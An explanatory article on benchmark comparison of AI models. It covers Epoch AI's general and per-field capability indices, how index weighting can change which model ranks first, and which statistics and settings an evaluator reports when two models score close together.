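Which of two systems leads may depend on the skill being tested. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has 166 points on Epoch AI's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. Epoch AI also calculates indexes for several individual fields. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone who used the general index to choose a model for programming would have picked the one that did worse on programming tests.

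Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Because Epoch AI scales every field to the general index, one can use the indices to compare two models in the same field, but not to tell whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

Fable's lead over Astra in software engineering fits an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models had done better in that field than their general index predicted, which makes it less likely that Fable's lead was luck.

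A single number is much better for comparing models that are far apart than models that are close. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so a model that does well on one usually does well on others. GPT-5, with 150 points, is better than the original GPT-4, with 126, at most things. Among the leading models, the differences between one model's skills can be larger than the overall gap between models. Astra's indices for mathematics and software engineering are 6 points apart, three times its overall lead over Fable.

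When two models are each better at different skills, the weights in an index can decide which one ranks first. The October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index weights knowledge work, coding, science and general tests at a quarter each. If one model leads another by 6 points in science, trails by 4 in coding and is level in the rest, it leads overall by half a point. Moving a tenth of the total weight from science to coding would put it half a point behind, even if both models gave the same answers as before.

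### What should an evaluator report?

The table gives numbers for comparing two systems near the top of a test, using the 500-question example and any two of the systems with full marks at the Olympiad. Score gaps are in percentage points, and the limits are at 95% confidence.

| | 500-question test | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 475 of 500 (470 both right, 5 both wrong) | 6 of 6 (all both right) |
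| Discordant items | 15 to 10 | 0 to 0 |
| Interval for A's lead | −1 to 3 | −39 to 39 |
| Largest score gap not ruled out | 3 | 39 |
| Largest discordant ratio not ruled out | 3.7 to 1 | no limit |

Splitting the ties into questions both systems got right and questions both got wrong shows whether the test was too easy or too hard. Claims that two models are equally good most often omit the largest gap that the results don't rule out. On the 500-question test, among questions that only one system gets right, A could still be winning nearly four for each one it loses. If the evaluator tested several skills, each skill needs its own column of results.

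The evaluator should report these numbers with the exact version of each model, its effort setting, its tools, any limits on tokens or time, the cost, the number of runs, and the treatment of blank answers. The evaluator should also state whether anyone rechecked the answer key for the discordant items. Leaving out even one of these can mislead readers. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 4% at medium effort, but Artificial Analysis put it at 11% at high effort in October 2026.
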